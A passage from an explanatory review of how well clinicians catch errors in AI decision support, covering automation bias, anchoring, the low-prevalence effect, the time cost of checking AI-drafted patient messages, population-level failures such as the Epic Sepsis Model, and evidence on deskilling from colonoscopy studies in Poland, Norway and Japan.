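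Clinicians can also avoid being misled by taking little notice of the AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found low overall reliance on the AI among 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions in an online study. The mammography experiments would suggest the opposite.

However, clinicians who rely little on AI may still review its advice poorly. Küper and colleagues distinguished relative AI reliance, how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, from relative self-reliance, how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A dermatologist who ignores the AI scores perfectly on self-reliance and zero on AI reliance. She avoids only the errors she would have avoided alone, so the hospital gains nothing from the tool. The dermatologists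 in an online study also had no patients waiting, so they had less reason to rely on the AI than they would at work.

### Moving towards advice without accepting it

Counting whether clinicians accept or reject advice misses some of its influence. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's recommendation. Festor and colleagues measured how far they moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (adopting the AI's dose), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician can therefore stop the AI's dose from reaching the patient and still adjust her own dose towards it. The physicians who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for senior help, which would limit the damage where such help is available.

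*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured this effect in pathology. In the study, 28 experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. A genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

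The experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average of their own earlier estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Suppose an expert correctly judges that a sample is 20% tumour cells, and the AI's estimate is 40%. Moving 44% of the way towards the AI's estimate raises hers to about 29%. She now passes a sample that is unfit for the test, although she never accepted the AI's figure.

People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Some movement is sensible, since the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. It becomes a problem when people give too much weight to bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's poorer estimates influenced the experts less than its better ones did, but still influenced them.

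With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12. Decisions that depended on the 25% threshold did not show the same benefit. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert followed the AI across that threshold, which corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, because in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates an expert who had been right changed to a wrong answer after seeing incorrect AI advice. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate doesn't mean that experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. The AI also may not have caused all 38 changes. Experts' estimates vary a lot in this task, and someone who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any help. A second unaided round would have shown how often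 that happens.

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They gave the AI a weight of 0.48 under this limit and 0.41 without it. Each half had 19 spoiled judgements, but the estimates were off by an average of about 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. The experts also felt more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. A reviewer's confidence in her final answer is therefore poor evidence that she has checked the AI's answer.

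### Wrong advice from people

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Wrong advice misled them to a similar degree under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general susceptibility to advice. The experiments on mammograms, brain scans and tumour cells had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that clinicians defer to machines in particular.

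Other evidence suggests that people can give more weight to a machine's advice than to a person's. Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced final decisions significantly more than human advice did. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved an average of about 30% of the way towards advice, and other research in which they moved an average of about 45% of the way towards advice from algorithms. Those averages come from different tasks, so the source of the advice may explain little of the gap.

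Whether clinicians are swayed by AI in particular or by any advice affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. If people are susceptible to advice in general, a hospital gains less than it might expect from adding a second human reviewer who can see the first one's opinion. In the intensive-care simulation, the researcher playing the nurse tried to talk physicians out of their decisions about unsafe recommendations. About 95% kept to their decisions, but two junior physicians who had planned to stop an unsafe recommendation changed their minds and let it through.

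### Why the results differ so much

The catch rates differ partly because of how willing people were to intervene. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. About half of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

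The table below compares these results with those of the two other experiments that give both rates. The last column gives the break-even point from the previous section, the AI error rate above which review removes more errors than it adds.

| Reviewers | Wrong advice corrected or stopped | Correct advice spoiled or stopped | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
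| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 50% | 16.5% | 25% |
| Intensive-care physicians (Festor and colleagues) | 83% | 29% | 26% |

The intensive-care physicians stopped far more bad advice than the nurses and physicians who read about fictional patients, but they also stopped far more good advice, and the break-even point is almost the same for both groups. If an AI is wrong less than about a quarter of the time, reviewers who behave as these did would add more errors than they remove, and few hospitals would knowingly use a less accurate AI.

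This comparison is probably too harsh on the reviewers. It counts stopping a safe dose as a mistake even if the physician's own dose was just as good, and it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. The AI was wrong in at least 30% of the cases in all three experiments, and people may override an AI less often when its errors are rarer.

Reviewers who would have misjudged a case alone can correct the AI only by luck, so difficulty limits what they can catch. Taib and colleagues' figures allow a rough division of the cancers that the AI missed. Readers found 39% with the AI. They would probably have missed about 29% anyway, since they missed that many alone. They could find the remaining 32% alone but missed them when they had the AI. Better protection against automation bias could recover at most that 32%, and catching the other 29% would require better readers or better images.

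The loss is also large compared with that seen with older decision-support software. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. On the cancers that the AI missed, the screening readers' miss rate more than doubled, from 29% to 61%. These may be images on which people are unsure enough of their own judgement to abandon it.

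Seniority helps, but not consistently. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and the senior readers of brain scans ignored the false marks. In pathology, the AI's influence weakened slightly with each additional five years or so of experience. Physicians with at least five years' experience in intensive care stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and their juniors stopped 79%, which is not a significant difference. The juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% of the time, against 28%), so if those requests count as catching the error, they did at least as well as the seniors.

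The screening readers' results complicate the case for relying on seniority. These readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the AI's false marks did not sway them, but they still missed cancers that it had not marked. Experience may help people judge what the AI has marked more than it helps them keep searching when it has marked nothing. If so, a hospital that tests its senior staff only with false alarms cannot conclude that they are safe reviewers.

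How easily a clinician can check the advice probably matters most, though no experiment here varied it on its own. A false mark on a brain scan shows the reader where to look, so an expert can check it quickly. If the AI has marked nothing, the reader has to search the whole image again, which is the work the tool was supposed to reduce. A physician can easily compare an extreme dose recommendation with the dose they have just chosen. A BI-RADS category is harder to check because it is itself a judgement. Even when shown the correct category, radiologists in the mammography experiment chose a different one about a fifth of the time.

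Reviewers therefore most reliably catch the errors that are easiest to recognise, which a simple automatic limit on doses may also stop. For subtler errors, a good check may exist but be too slow to use. A pathologist who doubts the AI's estimate could count the tumour cells, which is more accurate than judging by eye but takes too long for routine work.

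## Rare errors, heavy workloads and the effort of checking

Reviewers in experiments have unusually good conditions for catching AI errors. In each of the three experiments compared above, the AI was wrong in at least 30% of cases, and participants had few cases to review and no clinic to run. In daily use, a good AI is rarely wrong, clinicians have a steady stream of cases, and each check takes time from other work. All of these differences probably reduce the share of errors that clinicians catch, but researchers have measured the effect of errors being rare far better than the effects of the other differences.

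### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

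In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

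The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since radiologists should try at least as hard when they believe the patients are real.

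When targets are rare, people seem less willing to report them but no worse at telling them from other things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found a large shift in willingness but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true average shift could be smaller.

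The clinic figures do not fully fit this account. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a change in willingness of that size would raise the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, well short of the clinic's 30%. The clinic's false alarm rate comes from only 50 readings, too few to settle the matter, but hurry or distraction may explain part of the gap.

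Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Clinicians seldom get such immediate feedback, so the shifts may be smaller in practice than in laboratory studies.

None of this research asked people to look for an AI's mistakes. But cancers that an AI has missed are even rarer targets than cancers in general. In North America, three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If the figure is four and an AI marks 90% of the cancers, an unmarked cancer appears in one examination in 2,500. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations a day would come across one about every ten working weeks.

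*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that correct computer marks reduce misses of rare cancers, so the AI may help a clinician find more cancers overall. But she becomes less useful as a check on the AI, because she has little reason to expect an unmarked cancer in the next image.

When errors are rare, it can be sensible for a reviewer to become less willing to intervene, as it was for the hypothetical endocrinologist with the 2% tool, but reviewers can also drift into this without anyone deciding that they should. Both the catch rate and the false override rate should therefore be lower in daily hospital use than in an experiment with many AI errors.

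Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in 2010 and found that people also monitor a reliable system less closely, particularly when other tasks compete for their attention. A reader who has become less willing to intervene may see a suspicious area and dismiss it. Encouraging readers to speak up would do little for one who has stopped monitoring, because that reader may never look at the area.

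### Replies that physicians sent without correcting

Primary-care physicians have many competing tasks, and some now use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians review such drafts by giving 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites a set of 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the reply.

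Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. All but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

Epocrates reports that the physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. They sent about 70% with the error still in place, so they must have edited roughly 30% without fixing it. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of review would count those replies as checked.

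The experiment may understate the problem because more than a fifth of its drafts were wrong, and errors may be rarer in daily use. But a physician who knows her patient might notice mistakes that she would miss with a fictional one.

In practice, clinicians often don't use the drafts. At a large health system in New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in pilots with real patients, clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it. This suggests that they checked drafts more closely than in the simulation, although many of the edits could have been to tone or length.

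AI tools also draft notes of patients' visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians in one pilot left 14.9% of 960 such notes unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show how often review failed.

Human review can work well on written drafts. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology for clinical notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common, so reviewers had good reason to look for them, and a misheard word is often obvious in context. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper. A clinician may have to recall the conversation to notice that the note leaves out an allergy.

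### When objecting takes more work than agreeing

Rejecting a draft takes a physician more work than accepting it, because the physician has to write a better one instead of just sending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took extra effort. The 2,784 participants were crowdworkers, not clinicians.

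In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked participants to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with one figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. The figures were presented as an AI's output, but the researchers had chosen them. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value when they rejected one.

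Participants who had to enter a value let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra step therefore seems to have made people less willing to object, without making them worse at recognising errors.

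A clinic could reasonably dislike this trade-off even if accuracy stayed the same, because uncorrected errors may be more harmful than other errors. In the thyroid clinic, completing the paperwork for an override also takes more work than typing a number.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but people may also have been trying as hard as they could at a task they found difficult.

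Participants with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so a tendency to object was likely to improve accuracy. It might not do so with an AI that is rarely wrong, so the result does not mean a hospital should choose sceptics as reviewers.

The first three figures, which did not count, were either all correct or all wrong, and this had no significant effect on how people judged the other seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust. The result is weak evidence about clinicians who have used a reliable tool every day for a year.

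The type of error mattered much more than these incentives or first impressions. Participants caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. The errors appeared in different tables, so other differences between them may have contributed, but the pattern supports the idea that reviewers catch the errors they can easily check.

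Ten tables may also be too few to show how people behave once they tire of making corrections. Beck and colleagues leave open whether radiologists would respond to AI suggestions in the same way.

### How long full verification takes

Primary-care physicians typically spend 1.5 hours a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That is 36 seconds per message. Suppose an AI drafts a reply to every message and a full check takes two minutes. In that time, the physician has to open the patient's record, confirm the relevant drugs and test results, and compare them with the draft. Verifying all 150 drafts would take

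$$150 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 5 \text{ hours}.$$

However, most messages do not need a reply. In the New York system, 80% received none, but the AI drafted replies to those too, which gave physicians more to review. If the physician could ignore these drafts without spending any time on them and check only the 30 replies she intended to send, she would need one hour, two-thirds of the time she now spends on her entire inbox.

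The drafts would save her some time in return. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, or ten minutes over 30 replies, but cautions that the mental effort of reviewing them may cancel out the saving. Some of the hour of checking would be needed anyway, because a physician who writes her own replies also has to look things up. If she already looked up that much, the drafts would save only a little time. If she looked up less, checking everything could easily take longer than writing the replies herself.

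A study of 146,000 patient-portal messages suggests that AI drafts can slow clinicians down even without such thorough checks. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researchers compared AI drafts with replies written by healthcare professionals, which is an indirect way to estimate the work.

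In simulations that *For the record* summarises, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes.

The time spent per error found also rises as the AI improves. A reviewer spends an average of $t/(a \cdot c)$ minutes for each error she catches, where $t$ is the number of minutes per check, $a$ is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and $c$ is the share of errors she catches. With two-minute checks that catch every error, this is 3.3 hours if 1% of drafts are wrong and 33 hours if 0.1% are. An error could be harmful enough to justify 33 hours of checking, but at that error rate, a physician who sends 30 replies a day has to check drafts every day to catch an error perhaps once in seven weeks. The same calculation applies to an engineer who reviews AI-written code.

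If a hospital buys a drafting tool to save time and also lists physician review as its safeguard, the time it expects to save may be the time that review requires. Reviewers who hurry may also make worse mistakes, as pathology experts did under a ten-second limit in a study by Rosbach and colleagues.

### Failures that no single case reveals

Some failures would escape even a reviewer with unlimited time for every patient. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of a later test on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition (its positive predictive value).

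The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The model also correctly raised no flag for 83% of patients without sepsis. These rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms.

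A clinician would see that most alerts were false, but she could not conclude from that alone that the model was poor. Because sepsis is uncommon, even a better model that flagged 80% of cases, with the same false alarm rate as the actual model, would be correct in only about a quarter of its alerts. If alerts are independent, a clinician who saw ten of them would see at most one correct alert about 66% of the time with the actual model and about 24% of the time with the better one. She would often be unable to tell the two models apart from her own experience.

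She would learn even less from the cases the model missed. When an unflagged patient turns out to have sepsis, the clinician treats the patient, but she can't judge the model from one miss because even an excellent model would miss some cases. Someone has to count the sepsis patients the model did not flag to discover that it misses two-thirds of cases. The validation covered a single health system, so the model's accuracy may have differed elsewhere, but clinicians at other hospitals would have had the same difficulty judging it.

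*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for additional care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated replacing spending with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

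A doctor reviewing one patient's score could have confirmed that the algorithm had calculated it correctly from the spending data. The bias became visible only when researchers compared scores with illness across 49,618 patients, which is a job for whoever monitors the whole system.

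## Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians may get worse at reviewing an AI's output as they use it, even if the AI stays the same. A clinician can reliably correct the AI only in cases she could have judged herself. She needs practice to keep that ability, and she gets less of it if the AI does more of the judging.

A clinician's catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors that she catches, is roughly $s \cdot r$. Here $s$ is the share of those errors that she would get right if she judged the case alone, and $r$ is the share of that group that she still catches when she can see the AI's answer. Deskilling lowers $s$, and automation bias lowers $r$.

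Even a modest decline in skill can make review harmful. When the tool misclassified 10% of nodules, the hypothetical endocrinologist's review lowered the error rate to 9.5%. If she caught 40% of the tool's errors instead of 50% and nothing else changed, the error rate would be 10.5%, which is higher than it would be without her review.

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes physicians shifting from diagnosing independently to validating the AI's recommendations. It distinguishes deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never acquire a skill because the AI keeps supplying the answers. *Ontological deskilling* adds that people who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it and to have their mistakes corrected. Bainbridge made much the same argument about process plants in 1983, but the first direct evidence from routine clinical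 work with AI came only in 2025.

### Fewer adenomas at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, the doctor, an endoscopist, passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. AI tools mark suspected adenomas on the screen. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. But nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that she missed, so a lower rate can mean that she missed more or that fewer patients had any.

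Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, endoscopists worked with or without AI depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

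Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5), so the true fall could be small or large. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres. If the patients were comparable, the endoscopists missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

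They may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could not rule out a fall of almost half.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to Science Media Centre España that the endoscopists may have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

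These totals exclude screening colonoscopies. Part of the increase may have replaced screening work, so the endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

The two groups of patients also differed. The second included more men, who have adenomas more often, but it was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become more common with age. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

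Detection was also lower with the AI switched on, which is harder to explain. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. AI raises detection in many trials, so the rate should have risen if nothing else had changed. Something other than the AI may have lowered detection on all days, or the endoscopists may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, with its marks only partly making up for this. The difference could also be due to chance.

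Budzyń and colleagues take these figures as a warning about trials. Researchers who began a trial after the AI was introduced would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and concluded that the AI helped, without noticing that both rates were lower than before.

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, including one that dropped by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. This may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. But if that were the whole explanation, the two centres with low initial rates should have improved, and they got slightly worse.

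Five of the 19 endoscopists accounted for much of the fall. The adenoma detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, including 26 among the five women's patients. The explanation may have nothing to do with sex, because in such a small group a change in one or two endoscopists' circumstances could have had a large effect. Still, most of the endoscopists had lower rates afterwards, and only four had higher ones.

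### Lost skill or changed behaviour

Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They may recognise adenomas as well as ever but find fewer because they search less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who over-rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which are largely changes in behaviour. The researchers also told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

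Budzyń and colleagues try to rule out an ordinary drift in performance by arguing that such experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change much over a short period. The same argument makes it unlikely that the AI eroded their skills in three months. The endoscopists also kept practising unaided, doing 648 of the second period's 1,382 colonoscopies without AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change differently in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call it "skill reallocation", meaning that an endoscopist who can count on the AI to mark growths may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading.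 They go too far in claiming that the Polish study shows such reallocation, because endoscopists did not significantly improve on any outcome the study reported.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they had AI. They infer that endoscopists with AI wait for its marks instead of searching systematically. If this habit persists when the AI is off, detection will fall even if endoscopists have lost no skill. The experiment supports the inference about how endoscopists search with AI, but it did not test whether the habit persists without it.

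A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the cause is habit or lost skill, but a hospital would need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Endoscopists might correct a habit quickly once someone pointed it out, while a lost skill would take retraining. To distinguish the two, researchers could show endoscopists recordings with known adenomas before and after months of AI use, and ask them to search as carefully as they can. They could also take the AI away and see whether the endoscopists' detection recovers.

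### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured how often endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth that may be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more. This measure does not require a laboratory result.

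| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The two measures also differ, so if the additional adenomas that endoscopists missed were mostly under 5 mm, the adenoma detection rate would fall but the Norwegian measure might not.

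Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A quick recovery would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

But the Norwegian study may have been a weak test of skill loss. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. The inexperienced group did find more with AI, but by the last phase they had about 17 more months of practice, which could have hidden any loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

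Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied an arrangement closer to the Polish one. A single centre in Japan installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it over three years. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the installation continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

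This is evidence against the idea that using AI for some patients is enough to make endoscopists worse with the rest. It also counts somewhat against Pedersen and colleagues' explanation, because the centre used AI throughout. However, ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was especially large among less experienced endoscopists, which cannot be right, because everyone in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

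A steady adenoma detection rate can also hide a change in what endoscopists find, because a tiny adenoma counts the same as a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists found more large adenomas in the group without AI, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often there. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. If so, an endoscopist could maintain her detection rate while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

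A simpler explanation may be that patients with more serious disease went more often to rooms without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study was not randomised, and the researchers could match the two groups only on recorded characteristics. The letter's comparison also concerns what endoscopists find while using AI, so it provides little evidence of what they can do without it.

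Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. That seems right. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much AI use lowers that performance, because two later studies found no decline.

### Other specialties and trainees

Outside colonoscopy, the literature on deskilling contains much more concern than measurement. Natali and colleagues' systematic review covers 22 articles in fields from radiology to psychiatry. Six were qualitative studies of people's attitudes and opinions, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The review identifies 17 concerns about lost skills, including in physical examination and clinical judgement, but the articles do not establish how often such losses occur or how large they are. Some articles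 treat over-reliance as a cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a result. The journal accepted the review eight days before the Polish study appeared online.

Later work has not filled the gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed specialists in lung procedures about perceived risk but did not test their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a search for studies across medicine in July and August 2026, reports direct evidence of deskilling only from the Polish centres. It classes that evidence as a "signal" and notes that the evidence does not show that the loss lasts or that it happens in other specialties.

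There is better evidence outside medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research on airline pilots in which heavy use of automation weakened manual flying skills. It shows that automation can erode a professional skill, but not how fast a doctor's skill would fade, because flying by hand and recognising an adenoma are different abilities.

Trainees could be at greater risk than experienced doctors because they have not yet acquired the skill, but the limited evidence from colonoscopy does not show harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists kept no clear benefit from the AI, but they did not fall below their starting point either.

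The experienced endoscopists in these studies learned to find adenomas before AI arrived. Even if their skills proved durable, the next generation's might not.

### Taking over and catching errors

The Polish study measures how well endoscopists work when the AI is off. If using the AI did cause the fall, a clinic whose AI broke down would give its patients worse examinations than it did before buying the AI. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or stop a high-risk system, but stopping it protects patients only if someone can still do the work well without it.

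Taking over from AI after a real failure would probably be harder than in the study. On days without AI, the centres' equipment switched the AI off automatically, so endoscopists did not have to notice a fault. A failing tool might keep running but mark fewer growths. The endoscopist would then have to notice the fault before taking over.

The study does not measure how well endoscopists catch the AI's errors while it is running. To measure that, researchers would need to know which adenomas the AI missed and how many of those the endoscopist found anyway. Taib and colleagues did this for mammograms, but their readers had little experience of working with AI, so their study cannot show how years of use would affect readers' ability to catch its errors.

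The two effects could compound. In the mammogram study, $s$ is about 0.71 and $r$ about 0.55, because readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers alone and 39% with the AI. If years of AI use lowered the readers' unaided detection by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study, and $r$ stayed the same, they would find about 31% of those cancers with the AI. Removing automation bias completely would raise this to 57%, still well below the original 71%.

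This calculation uses a number from a different task and assumes that skill fades equally for all cancers. A reader might mainly lose the ability to find the kinds of cancer that the AI marks reliably, because she no longer has to look for them. Her unaided performance would then fall sharply, but her ability to catch the AI's errors would decline much less, until a software update changed which cancers the AI missed.

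A hospital that records only its results with AI cannot see $s$ decline, because the AI can make up for the loss on most cases. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking clinicians' performance with and without AI.

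## Trials in which clinicians with AI do better

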